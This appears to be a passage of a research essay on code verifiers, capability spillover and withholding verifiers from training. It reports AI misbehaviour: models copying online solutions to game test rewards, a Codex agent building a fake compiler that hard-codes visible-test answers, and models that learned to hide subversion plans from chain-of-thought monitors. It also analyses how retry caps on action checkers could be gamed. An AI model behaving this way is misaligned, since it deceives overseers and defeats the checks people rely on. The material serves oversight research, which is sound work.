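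The evidence so far suggests that making a verifier useless for training also makes it worse for oversight, because overseers need the same properties that training does. To block bad code, they have to set a minimum score and apply it to one program at a time. The version that worked well for training gave clearly different scores to right and wrong repairs, so a reliable threshold was possible, while the other version's scores overlapped. If a safety team made a verifier worse until it failed as a reward, developers could still use it to pick the best of 32 attempts, but it would be poor at blocking bad code. This evidence comes from only two verifiers, and a better design might be useful for oversight but not for training.

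### Written feedback

Written feedback gives the generator the most information. Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of feedback by adding a critic, a separate and usually cheaper model that inspects the work, runs its own checks and reports its findings. Four versions of the critic raised average success by 5.9 to 9.5 points on Terminal-Bench and 3.9 to 6.6 points on SWE-bench Verified, and none raised total costs by more than 25%. In one task, an agent had to translate a program into Python from COBOL, an old business language. The Python program passed the agent's own tests, but the critic tried a calculation with a negative result and found that the program wrote a minus sign that the original would have left out. The agent reproduced the error, fixed it and passed. Even small critics can help larger agents in this way, as *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) found with six of them.

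*Beyond the Verdict* helps separate the value of retrying from the value of feedback. The open model GPT-OSS-120B revised programs for competition problems up to eight times. The table shows its average best score out of 100.

| What the model had for each revision | Easier problems | Medium problems | Hardest problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revision (starting programs) | 73.8 | 62.8 | 12.8 |
| Its previous program only | 89.6 | 81.6 | 28.5 |
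| Official verdict and score | 94.3 | 86.0 | 35.5 |
| ARBITER's verdict and diagnosis | 95.4 | 89.2 | 39.1 |

On the hardest problems, revising without feedback more than doubled the score. The official verdict added 7 points and ARBITER's feedback almost 4 more, although ARBITER had no access to the official tests. The table is only a rough guide to how much each kind of information helps, because the experiment did not give each method the same computing power and the best-of-eight scores rely on the official judge to pick the best program.

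The total effect can be large. On problems from the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, GPT-OSS-120B had an expected score of 385 with ARBITER's feedback, above the gold-medal threshold of 361. With feedback from the official judge and the same limit on submissions, its expected score was 335.

Feedback also helps on less tidy work. *Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed 129 requests that users had made to coding agents. Written feedback raised the results' quality scores by an average of 10 points across 19 combinations of model and agent software. But the same scoring guide was used to shape the feedback and grade the revisions, so users might notice less improvement than the scores suggest.

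### OpenAI's code reviewer

OpenAI's code reviewer, which Trębacz and colleagues described in December 2025, gives written feedback on pull requests. Most earlier attempts at automatic review showed a model only the changed lines, but this reviewer can read all the files in a project's repository and run code. With this access, GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms, and training specifically for review improved the results further. By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI.

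The team preferred to miss some bugs rather than raise many false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. It wanted comments with a high expected value, which it defined as:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct comment saves an hour, checking any comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20. A comment with an 80% chance of being right then saves a net 34 minutes on average, while one with a 20% chance loses 14.

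The reviewer comments on 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex, and authors change the code after 46% of those comments. If each pull request that drew comments received only one, about one in six Codex-written pull requests would change as a result. For pull requests written by people, authors change the code after 53% of comments.

When an author accepts a comment, oversight has worked, because a person has learned of a problem in AI-written code and decided to correct it. The customer also gets better code than Codex produced alone. Most of the value of finding an ordinary bug comes from fixing it, so OpenAI couldn't keep the safety benefit of these comments without also improving the product.

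The 46% figure measures how often people act on comments, not how often bugs disappear. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, simulated a rule that treats a concern as resolved once someone has changed the lines in question. When the problem was still present, the rule called it resolved 72.9% of the time. These were small, artificial Python programs, so the error rate tells us little about OpenAI's reviewer, but some of the changes people make in response to its comments will presumably be incomplete or mistaken too.

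*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) studied 54,791 review comments by five AI agents and found that suggested replacement code was the strongest predictor that developers would resolve a comment. A company that wants developers to act on its AI reviewer's comments therefore has a reason to let the reviewer write code, which is part of the generator's job.

### Limits on retries and feedback

One way to reduce these gains is to show verdicts only to people, but this is hard to enforce because people can pass the verdicts on to the generator. Trębacz and colleagues note that developers at OpenAI often use Codex to make changes in response to the reviewer's comments. When they do, the comments still reach the generator, but more slowly.

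Human attention is also limited. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one routine permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who had seen 50 or more requests refused only about 5% of the dangerous commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had no verifier to advise them, so they may have been unusually careless. Still, a system that relies on people needs to ask them to make few decisions.

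A company could instead end the run at the first refusal and call in a person. In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions, this rule would have caused seven interruptions instead of three. Applied to the code reviewer, it would leave 36% of Codex's pull requests waiting for someone to deal with them. Banning retries therefore creates much less work for people when the verifier checks for rare, dangerous actions than when it checks for ordinary bugs.

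Both companies limit how many refusals an agent can get from its action checker. OpenAI interrupts Codex after three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews, to make it harder for Codex to game the reviewer. Anthropic returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If Auto-review catches 90.3% of harmful requests and each request is an independent trial, a single harmful request has a 9.7% chance of getting through. The chance that at least one gets through is 26% with three tries and 64% with ten. An approval resets the count of consecutive denials, so an agent that mixed harmful requests with routine ones could get closer to ten tries than three. An agent that learned from the explanation for each denial might do better still.

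A cap can also reduce spillover without making the system much less useful. In the running example, a system with the original verifier and three attempts delivers a correct program 64% of the time, compared with 75% with no limit. With the cap, cutting the verifier's false acceptances from 12 to 3 adds 7 points of capability, rather than the 17 it adds when retries are unlimited.

Caps do less to limit the gains from written feedback, because much of the improvement comes from the first round. In one of Zhang and colleagues' designs, a single review raised success on Terminal-Bench from 56.8% to 62.7%, and three more rounds raised it only to 66.1%. Giving the agent a verdict without a diagnosis may not limit the gains much either. On the hardest problems in the table above, the model gained 26 points with ARBITER's full feedback and 23 with repeated revision based on an official verdict.

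Companies also have little reason to adopt such limits for ordinary coding. OpenAI's developer guide *Build iterative repair loops with Codex* instead recommends a loop in which Codex reviews its work, applies changes, checks the result and repeats while problems remain.

### More capable systems and more capable models

A verifier that chooses among a model's attempts or gives it feedback makes the system more capable without improving the model itself, and the gain disappears when the owner switches the verifier off. A thief who copied the model's weights but not the verifier would get only the unaided model.

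A verifier also can't supply every ability that the model lacks. *Opera* (2026) tested a critic that gives coding agents written advice as they work. The critic raised the success rate of a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, by 12.4 points on Terminal-Bench and 15.0 points on SWE-Bench Pro. On DeepSWE, a harder benchmark, the model resolved no tasks with or without the critic.

These differences matter to a developer deciding whether to release a model's weights, or to a regulator who might want a dangerous capability switched off, but much less to anyone who can use the whole system. A safety test of the model alone could miss what customers can do with the model and verifier together, so evaluators should test the system that the company deploys.

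Even if nobody trains on a verifier's verdicts, it can also speed up AI development if it helps researchers build the next model sooner. Inside OpenAI, the reviewer checks every pull request, and Trębacz and colleagues credit it with protecting valuable experiments.

A verifier used only at deployment can still improve later models, because a company can save the attempts the verifier chose and train on them. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* describes a single critic that picks the best attempt for the user and also selects runs for training data. OpenAI favours separate verifiers for deployment and training, but its reason is that each job needs a different design.

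## Withholding a verifier from training

A company withholds a verifier when it keeps the verifier's verdicts, labels and weights out of the generator's training. This is stricter than deployment-only use because it also covers indirect routes into training, such as saved attempts. Withholding the verifier leaves the company with a weaker generator than it could have had. How much weaker depends on the training method and on what the company can use to check code instead.

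### What a training filter is worth

*The Verifier is the Curriculum* measures this drawback in two settings. In one, a model read a short description of a video game and had to write the complete project for Godot, a free game engine. The verifier was a launch check, which started each game without a display and accepted the project if the engine exited normally and reported no errors. It didn't test whether the game matched the description.

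The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 111 finished games. The model then wrote eight projects for each game's description. The researchers added the projects that passed the launch check to the finished games and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the larger collection. They did this three times, always using the newest model to write the projects. They tested each model on types of game left out of training. The share of projects that launched cleanly rose from 8.8% to 42.2%. The games also improved in ways the check didn't measure. According to an AI judge that played no part in training, the share that both launched and followed the description rose from 5.0% to 14.4%.

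To test whether the launch check caused the improvement, the researchers repeated the first round with a laxer check that ignored most errors. It accepted 887 of the model's 888 projects, although only 73 of them launched cleanly. After training on the same number of projects selected with the laxer check, the model launched cleanly 8.6% of the time, no better than before training. One round with the launch check had raised the figure to 13.6%. A company that withheld the launch check and used the laxer one instead would have lost all of that round's gain.

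In the other setting, competitive programming, the researchers controlled acceptance precision directly by building training sets of 1,300 programs that covered the same problems and differed only in how many programs were correct. They then trained a small model on each set. Before this training, the model had solved 20.4% of new problems.

| Share of training programs that were correct | Gain on new problems |
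|---|---|
| 100% | 7.39 points |
| 75% | 5.37 points |
| 50% | 3.59 points |
| 25% | 1.89 points |

The gain is almost exactly proportional to precision, and each figure comes from 23 training runs and 470 test problems, so the pattern is unlikely to be chance. At this rate, raising a verifier's acceptance precision from 75% to 92%, as the safety team does in the running example, would add roughly 1.3 points in one round of training. The same improvement added 17 points to a system that could resample without limit, though that system used a different generator and different tasks. A company can also train for more than one round, and a second round with the strictest filter added another 2.6 points.

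More data can sometimes replace a withheld filter. In *The Verification Horizon* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Alibaba's Qwen team trained a model on records of a stronger model writing whole software projects. Training on 9,139 records that an AI evaluator had rated highly raised the model's score from 11.4 to 23.5, while training on the same number of randomly chosen records raised it to 21.6. Training on all 19,050 records raised it to 24.8. A company that withheld this evaluator could have made up the loss by paying for about twice as much training data.

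This worked less well in the competitive programming experiment. Quadrupling the number of attempts from which the researchers picked training programs added 1.6 points when programs had to pass every test, but made no clear difference when passing half the tests was enough. The Qwen team's records probably needed less filtering because a strong model had written them and simple rules had already removed the obvious failures.

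### False acceptances and discarded correct code

When a verifier filters training data, accepting wrong programs does much more harm to the trained model than rejecting correct ones. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* reports two experiments that started from 944 correct programs. Replacing a quarter of them with wrong programs lowered the share of problems the trained model solved by 1.58 points. Discarding three quarters of the correct programs for each problem and refilling the set from the rest changed that share by 0.03 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

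A wrong program in the training data teaches the model a mistake. Discarding a correct program usually does less harm, because another one can teach much the same thing. It still costs money, since the generator has to make more attempts to fill the training set, and it would matter more if it left some problems with no correct programs.

The pattern changed when the researchers used the verifier as a reward in reinforcement learning, with a method that scores each attempt against the average of its batch. A false alarm then gives a correct program a below-average score, which trains the model to avoid that program instead of merely discarding it. When the researchers made the verifier reject a quarter of correct programs, the model's success rate on its training problems was 60.8%, compared with 69.6% with an accurate verifier. Fewer batches had identical rewards, so the model received more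 training signal, but much of the extra signal was wrong.

On new problems, the model trained with false alarms did 1.9 points worse than one trained with false acceptances, though the uncertainty was large enough that there may be no real difference. The experiment still shows that false alarms can't be treated as harmless in every kind of training. The result also makes it harder for a safety team to design a verifier that is useless for training. Extra false alarms would hardly affect a company that filters data, and extra false acceptances would make the verifier worse at oversight.

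### When the verifier catches cheating

Withholding a verifier from training can do much more harm when the verifier checks for cheating. The Qwen team trained a model to repair real bugs from GitHub, using tests as the reward. Programmers had already fixed these bugs, so the answers were often online, and a model that copied one got full credit. The team had deleted later changes from the projects' histories and cut off network access where a task didn't need it, but the model still found answers. In one set of training attempts, it retrieved an existing solution only 4.3% of the time. The attempts where it did so passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall, so training on the test results would have encouraged the model to retrieve solutions.

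The team added a monitor that examined each attempt's commands, network use and edits, and reduced the reward when it found a known shortcut. After each stretch of training, an AI reviewer searched recent attempts for new tricks, and the team added recurring ones to the monitor's list.

On three sets of software repairs, the model trained with the monitor passed 0.56% of tasks using a flagged shortcut, compared with 28.57% for a model trained without it. It passed 60.53% cleanly, compared with 40.22% for the other model. Its total pass rate was lower, at about 61% compared with 69%, so a company that looked only at test results would have concluded that the monitor made the model worse.

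The same monitor was used in training and to classify solutions as clean, so the model may have learned shortcuts that the monitor missed. A second monitor, kept out of training, could have checked for this. If most of the improvement is real, though, a company that withheld the monitor from training would have had a model that cheated more and solved fewer tasks honestly. This is a difficult case for withholding, because a monitor for cheating is the sort of verifier a safety team might build.

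Wang and colleagues conclude more broadly that verifiers and generators have to improve together. Early in training, a check is useful because it separates good attempts from bad ones. As the model improves, either nearly every attempt passes and there is little left to learn, or the model finds flaws in the check and training reinforces exploiting them. A better check allows further progress until the model outgrows it too. This account fits their run without the monitor, in which test results stayed high late in training while the rate of clean solutions fell sharply.

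This is good evidence about verifiers used as rewards. A withheld verifier isn't under the same pressure, but it can still become less effective, because stronger generators make mistakes that are harder to spot, as Iyengar's results suggested. Overseers therefore need to keep updating their verifier with examples of the newest generator's failures, but they don't need to give it to the training team. A company could maintain one verifier for training and another for oversight, though it would have to build and update both.

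### OpenAI's case for two verifiers

OpenAI already favours separate verifiers, for practical reasons. Trębacz and colleagues argue that a verifier used as a training reward should catch as many mistakes as possible, even if it raises many false alarms. It can also use extra information about the task, so it doesn't have to infer what the programmer wanted. A customer-facing reviewer has to raise few false alarms while working with incomplete instructions and unfamiliar coding conventions. A single verifier might do both jobs badly. For example, a generator trained to satisfy the customer-facing reviewer might write overly cautious or stylised code.

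The view that training checks can tolerate false alarms fits the results for filtering data better than those for reinforcement learning. But a reviewer tuned for few false alarms misses many bugs, so by this argument the code it accepts should make poor training data. If that is right, a company could withhold the reviewer from training and lose very little, which safety teams might welcome.

The inference holds for the reviewer as customers use it. The reviewer from the first section that flags only the 20 most obviously broken programs out of 100 accepts the other 80. Half of those are correct, compared with 40% of all 100. If gains are proportional to precision, as in the competitive programming experiment, filtering with this reviewer would add only about 0.7 points to a round of training.

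However, a training team doesn't have to use the reviewer at that setting. Trębacz and colleagues report that written instructions can move their reviewer between reporting only the most critical problems and reporting as many findings as possible. Suppose a more sensitive setting flags 57 of the 60 wrong programs and 20 of the 40 correct ones. More than a quarter of its flags would be mistaken, which would annoy developers, but 20 of the 23 programs it accepts would be correct, an acceptance precision of 87%. Discarding correct programs does little harm beyond requiring more attempts.

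Even at the quiet setting, a reviewer's complaints are useful for training because they are nearly always right. A training team can use them as a list of mistakes to teach the generator to avoid. Shipping a quiet reviewer therefore does little to keep its ability out of training unless the company also controls who can use the underlying model and the reviewer's comments.

### Degrees of withholding

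A company can withhold a verifier more or less completely. In the table, each rule adds to the ones above it.

| What the company withholds | What the rule forbids | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts | Using the verifier's judgements as rewards or to choose training data | Building a second verifier from the same labelled examples and training with that |
| Labels | Using the examples that taught or tested the verifier, such as lists of known bugs | Starting the next generator from the verifier's weights |
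| Weights | Building the generator from the verifier, or training one model to do both jobs | Rebuilding the verifier from a description of how it works |
| Design lessons | Telling the training team what made the verifier effective | Working out the same lessons independently |

Trębacz and colleagues describe the code generator and the reviewer in OpenAI's two-verifier arrangement as the same underlying model doing different tasks, so the arrangement doesn't withhold weights. That description doesn't establish whether training such a model to review code also makes it better at writing code, but a company that wants to rule out that effect has to keep two models.

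Lessons about how to design a verifier are the hardest to withhold. Wang and colleagues improved an AI evaluator just by rewriting its instructions. One version picked the best of up to four software projects 57.9% of the time, and three versions later it did so 67.4% of the time. They had told the evaluator to test each project from end to end, to judge the generator's code without repairing it first, and to read only as much of the code as it needed. A still more detailed version scored 59.6%. Anyone who reads these findings can apply them to a training reward. To prevent that, a safety team would have to keep its methods secret, including from other safety teams that could use them for oversight.

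Google partially withholds its monitors from training. In the table's terms, it withholds their verdicts but shares some of the lessons. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes a policy from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), under which the company avoids training directly against its monitors or using their outputs as a training signal. But Google uses the monitors' findings in its "hardening efforts", which appear to include closing loopholes in the environments where it trains models.

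The policy is mainly meant to keep a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes as it works, useful for monitoring. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that models planning to subvert a test often wrote their plans explicitly in this reasoning, where another model could detect them. When OpenAI penalised models for writing such plans during training, most of the misbehaviour continued and the models learned to hide their intent. OpenAI therefore recommended against applying strong training pressure to the chain of thought.

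### How a withheld verifier leaks

A withheld verifier most commonly influences training through the code it approves. Suppose a company blocks every program its verifier rejects, and a year later trains a new model on the code in its own repositories. In the running example, 75% of that code works, compared with 40% of what the generator originally wrote. The training team never looked at the verifier's verdicts, but those verdicts still determined which code was available to train on. Improving the verifier would raise the share of working code to 92%, the same benefit the team would have got by using it to filter the training data.

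To close this route, the company would have to record which code the verifier had judged and leave it out of training. At a company like OpenAI, which reviews every pull request automatically, that would exclude a lot of code. The company could instead train on the unreviewed first drafts, but those contain more mistakes. OpenAI's reviewer also works on code from outside the company, and neither rule would stop other AI developers from collecting the corrected versions where that code is public.

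People's reactions can also be used to judge a coding assistant's work. The Qwen team collected 125,528 records of senior engineers working with an assistant and had another model mark where the engineers seemed satisfied or dissatisfied, with replies such as "no, revert it" counted as negative. Training the assistant towards behaviour the engineers liked and away from behaviour they disliked gave a 59.8% success rate on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% for ordinary training on the same kind of records. On an internal benchmark of software repairs, the rate was 28.1% instead of 14.8%.

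The engineers in that study were giving their own opinions. But if an engineer reads a withheld verifier's report and then tells the assistant to fix a bug, that instruction looks like any other user feedback. A company that trains on such conversations would be training on the verifier's findings without knowing it. To prevent this, it would have to filter out every conversation in which someone had seen a report.

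A verifier can also improve the data and tests used in training. Trębacz and colleagues mention that OpenAI's reviewer exposed inconsistencies in datasets the company had trusted for evaluation. Correcting a faulty test makes later measurements more accurate, and it also improves the reward if the company trains on that test. Google's hardening work may have a similar effect. Forbidding such repairs would be counterproductive, because a training environment full of loopholes teaches models to cheat. Even a careful company will therefore probably accept some gain in capability from its verifier.

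A withheld verifier can also boost capability in a less obvious way, if a company uses it to choose between training runs. The company might train ten versions of a model without using the verifier, run it on each one's code, and release the version with the best score. If the versions' true success rates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points, picking the best of ten with a perfect verifier would add about 3 points on average. If the verifier's scores had a correlation of 0.6 with the true rates, the gain would be a little under 2 points.

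Using the verifier only to choose among versions of a model leaks much less information than using it in training. A choice among ten versions conveys at most 3.3 bits, while 100,000 accept-or-reject verdicts can convey up to 100,000 bits. The model therefore has far less opportunity to learn the verifier's particular weaknesses. The gain can still build up if the company repeats the choice for every model, and each choice favours versions whose mistakes the verifier misses.

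A policy of withholding a monitor from training can also fail by accident, even when everyone intends to follow it. For example, an engineer could mistakenly include the monitor's score in a training reward, and the model would learn from that score until someone noticed.

### Why a company might withhold a verifier anyway

A company that doesn't care about capability spillover still has a selfish reason to withhold some of its checks, because it needs to find out whether its software works. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could run, without limit, a set of tests that checked features one at a time. A hidden set checked whether the features worked together, as the written instructions required.

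The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. It could join two tables or group rows, but failed when a query required both. The gap between visible and hidden scores was generally larger on larger projects. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the amount of code, although project size explained only a modest part of the variation.

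The most extreme case was a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. The coding agent Codex first produced a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later stored precomputed answers to the visible tests in a 2,900-line table. This fake compiler passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search program that ran the agent kept the version with the best score on the visible tests, which was the fake compiler.

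Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap between visible and hidden scores as reward hacking, but they found that deliberate exploits like this one were rare. Most failures came from agents that built features separately and never made them work together. The result is similar for the company, because broken software passes the visible tests and looks finished.

None of the agents trained on these tests. They only saw the results as they worked, and in some runs a search program selected among their attempts. So to keep a check informative, the company has to keep it out of training and also hide it from the agent at work and from any program that picks the best attempt. That rules out most of the deployment uses that make a verifier commercially valuable. Withholding also doesn't guarantee that a monitor stays reliable. thezvi notes that monitoring a model's reasoning is getting harder for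 reasons other than direct training against monitors.

Revealing more tests instead of hiding them sometimes works. Adding visible tests that combined features cut the gap for the database task from 35 points to 9. For the C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points, apparently because the agent struggled to satisfy many conflicting demands at once. The gap barely changed on several other tasks.

A hidden check is most useful when it tests for a different kind of mistake than the visible tests do. Claude's C Compiler, which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision, passes a long-established suite of more than 900 C programs. When Zhao and colleagues ran it on their own tests, it passed 97.8% of the visible ones but only 83.3% of the hidden ones. It handled nearly all valid programs correctly. Almost all the failures involved invalid programs that it should have rejected, which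 the original suite did not include.

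## Whether learning to check code also teaches a model to write it

Suppose a safety team improves its verifier by training an AI model further in code review, and the company never uses the verifier's verdicts to train the generator, the model that writes code. If the verifier and the generator are separate models, the review training doesn't change the generator. If one model does both jobs, the training changes the generator too, and may make it better at writing code.

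One claim is that training a model to check code makes that same model better at writing it. If it is true, withholding verdicts can't prevent capability spillover wherever the two jobs share weights. A second claim is that a verifier's skill reaches a separate generator that never trains on anything the verifier produced. It is hard to see how that could happen, and the experiments in which a verifier improved a separate generator all trained the generator on the verifier's output. For example, *ATGen* (2025) describes a test-writing model that helped a code generator improve, but the researchers had used its tests as the generator's reward, which withholding would prevent.

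### Training a model only to judge answers

The clearest evidence for the first claim comes from mathematics. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained some models to solve problems and others only to judge answers. They used the open model Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

The solving models earned a reward when their final answer matched an answer key. The judging models first answered a set of problems, and the researchers marked the answers with the same kind of key. Each model then saw a problem with one of its own answers and earned a reward only for correctly judging whether the answer was right. Half of the answers it judged were right, so it couldn't do well by always giving the same verdict. Both kinds of training ran for 1,000 steps, and then all the models attempted problems from six benchmarks. The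 table gives their average accuracy and average solution length in tokens, the word fragments that language models write.

| Model size | Accuracy after solving training | Accuracy after judging training | Length after solving training | Length after judging training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

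The judging models solved about as many problems as the solving models and wrote much less. Chen and colleagues think this is because the judging models detect their own mistakes sooner. To test this, they had GPT-4.1 insert errors into half-finished solutions and asked models to continue them. The model trained to judge recovered more often than either the model trained to solve or the untrained one.

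Solving training may not have achieved much, which makes the tie in accuracy less impressive. The paper compares the trained models' solving accuracy with an untrained model's only at the smallest size, using majority votes among many answers on four of the benchmarks. The untrained model averaged 23.1%, the solving model 23.4% and the judging model 25.1%. Judging training improved accuracy by about 2 points, and solving training by only about 0.3. The published averages don't show how much either kind of training helped the two larger models.

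Learning to solve problems helped much less with judging. Chen and colleagues asked the models to judge solutions written by a different model. Training on solving changed their accuracy by +0.4, −4.6 and +4.4 points, from the smallest model to the largest, while training on judging raised it by 16.7, 5.9 and 5.0 points. Training on solving clearly failed to improve judging in the two smaller models, but it helped the largest almost as much as training on judging did.

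If the asymmetry holds for code, ordinary progress in writing code would not reliably produce good reviewers. Someone would have to train models specifically to review, and that training would also make them better at writing code. This would be a problem for a safety team that wants better oversight without boosting capability.

### Why mathematics may overstate the effect

The result may not carry over fully to code. To judge whether 42 is the right answer to a mathematics problem, a model usually has to solve the problem, so training it to judge answers may in effect have trained it to solve problems. Reviewing code often requires less, because one failing input can be enough to expose a bug.

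Chen and colleagues produced the labels from an answer key, so training the models to judge drew on the same correct answers as training them to solve. A reviewer trained on uncertain human opinions might not improve as much. The models also judged only their own answers during training, which may be an especially good way to learn their own weaknesses. A reviewer trained mostly on other people's code would get less of that benefit.

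The models were also small by current standards. A large model already trained extensively to solve problems may gain less from learning to judge solutions, or it may be better able to apply what it learns. Chen and colleagues leave this question open, and experiments with small models can't settle it.

### What happens with code

Two studies trained models only to check code and then measured how well they wrote it. They disagree, at least on the surface.

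*Critique-Coder* (Ruan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) rewarded a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for correctly judging whether a different model's solutions to programming problems were right or wrong. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead rewarded a 1.5-billion-parameter model for writing tests that expose faulty programs. The table compares each model with versions trained only to write code and versions trained both to write code and to check it. The first row gives the average of five coding scores, and the other two give the share of problems solved at the first attempt.

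| Study and benchmark | Untrained | Trained to write | Trained to check | Trained to do both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues, average | 44.8 | 45.7 | 44.5 | 47.2 |
| Xu and colleagues, TACO | 5.6% | 11.2% | 7.9% | 12.3% |
| Xu and colleagues, LiveCodeBench | 14.4% | 18.5% | 16.0% | 20.6% |

In the test-writing study, learning to check code improved the model's code-writing roughly two fifths as much as learning to write code did, though the model had never been rewarded for a working program. In the other study, learning to judge code barely changed the average score. The judging model's score on LiveCodeBench rose from 54.2% to 56.6%, matching the model trained to write code, but its score on a harder benchmark fell from 20.9% to 17.6%. Ruan and colleagues suspect that a model trained only to judge tends to assess solutions when it should be writing complete ones. They also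 used LiveCodeBench to decide which version of each model to keep, so both models' scores on that benchmark are probably inflated.

The studies may have reached different results because their tasks differed. Writing a test requires working out what a correct program would output, which is close to solving the problem, while a yes-or-no judgement can be made without working out the output. The difference may also come from the models. Ruan and colleagues started with a fairly capable model that gained less than a point even when trained to write code, so there was little improvement for training on judging to match.

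Companies are unlikely to train a coding model only to review code, so results from training on both writing and judging are more relevant to them. Those results are also more consistent. Ruan and colleagues got their best result by replacing a fifth of the writing tasks with judging tasks. This beat training on writing alone by 1.5 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 1.7 points for the 8-billion-parameter model. It also helped outside programming. The smaller model averaged 52.8% on four sets of logic puzzles, compared with 48.8% after training only to write code and 46.7% before any of this training.

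*V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) went further and used half of the training attempts for checking. For each problem, its model wrote four programs and made four comparisons between programs, while a baseline trained only to write produced eight programs. The model trained on both tasks solved more problems at the first attempt on three benchmarks, by 2.9, 2.7 and 8.7 points. It had practised writing half as much, so the checking practice must have improved its code writing more than the writing practice it replaced would have.

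Most of this evidence comes from short competition problems. *Hybrid-Gym* (2026) reports that training agents to write stand-alone programs transferred poorly to fixing issues in whole software projects, so the sizes of these gains may not carry over. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) provides the closest evidence for that kind of work. It tested agents on 270 software repairs that they had not trained on. An agent rewarded only for correct repairs resolved 39.6%. Adding a reward for verification raised this to 40.7%, and a version that gave finer-grained credit reached 43.0%. These are only three and nine more repairs than the first agent made, so the direction agrees with the other studies but the size is uncertain.

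As in mathematics, training a model to write code did little to improve its checking. Xu and colleagues had each model write 16 programs for every TACO problem and choose one using its own tests. Choosing added 7.5 points for the model trained to write tests and only 0.8 for the model trained to write code. This may be because good testing depends more on knowing how particular programs go wrong than on knowing the solution. *Coding Triangle* (2025) supports this, finding that a detailed human explanation of how to solve a problem did not noticeably improve the tests models wrote.

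Training a model to check code doesn't always make it a good checker, though. Ruan and colleagues had their combined model write ten programs for each problem and then judge every program 64 times. Picking the program with the most favourable judgements worked no better than not selecting at all. A company that trains a model to review code could therefore end up with one that writes code better but reviews it little better than before.

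### Models that filter their own code

A model can also use its existing ability to check code to make its own training data. Lu and colleagues found that models gain least from checking their own answers, but even that gain can be enough to train on.

In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang (2026) started with about 9,000 programming questions without solutions. They had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model write eight solutions to each question and then check them itself, without running any code. The model first guessed the question from the solution and compared its guess with the real question. It then looked for factual or logical errors, and finally judged whether the solution was complete and correct. It repeated each stage five times, and a solution had to pass every time. Lee and Liang then trained the model on the first passing solution to each question.

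On two sets of LiveCodeBench problems, the model's success rate rose from 45.1% to 49.0% and from 37.5% to 41.9%, an average gain of 4.2 points. (The paper's abstract gives 8.3, which is the sum of the two gains.) Training on unfiltered solutions lowered the scores to 43.0% and 36.4%, so the improvement depended on filtering with the model's own checks. Models with 0.6 and 8 billion parameters also improved, by 2.1 and 5.0 points. The 8-billion-parameter model started out below the 4-billion-parameter one, which is unusual, so some of its gain may reflect a measurement problem.

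A company that withheld an outside verifier could therefore still run this loop. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) suggests that the loop would continue even without a way to run programs. The researchers trained models to predict what a program would do. The models then used their predictions to choose and repair their own solutions, with results fairly close to those from real execution.

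The design of the checks mattered too. In mathematics, replacing the three stages with a single question about whether the solution was correct cut the average gain from 8.4 points to 4.9. Lee and Liang had adapted the stages from a benchmark of unsolved questions, whose creators used them to screen answers before human experts reviewed them. A method for helping people assess answers therefore also improved the model that wrote them, without any transfer of verdicts or weights.

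Withholding an outside verifier can still slow such a loop. In *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, Zhang (2026) trained a model for five rounds on its own solutions to school mathematics problems, using different filters. The model started at 80.5%.

| Filter on the model's solutions | Accuracy after five rounds |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the model's most common answer | 85.1% |
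| Correct final answer | 85.8% |
| Correct final answer and sound steps | 91.0% |

The model's own majority vote produced a gain of 4.6 points, compared with 10.5 for an outside program that recomputed the arithmetic and looked for contradictions between steps. Withholding that program would have eliminated more than half of the gain. Accuracy with the vote peaked at 86.1% in the third round, while accuracy with the outside program was still rising in the fifth. An outside code reviewer might have a smaller advantage, because arithmetic is unusually easy to recompute and the program also had the correct answers.

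These results suggest another way review training could improve code writing when the same model does both. Besides improving the model's writing directly, the training could make it better at filtering its own training data. None of these studies measured the two effects together.

### When the writer and reviewer are one model

Learning to check code could also teach OpenAI's models to write it. Trębacz and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that the company had trained its code reviewer as part of GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and that Codex used the same underlying model to write and review code. They expected the two abilities to improve together. The open model in *Kimi-Dev* (2025) also learns both to fix bugs and to write the tests that reproduce them.

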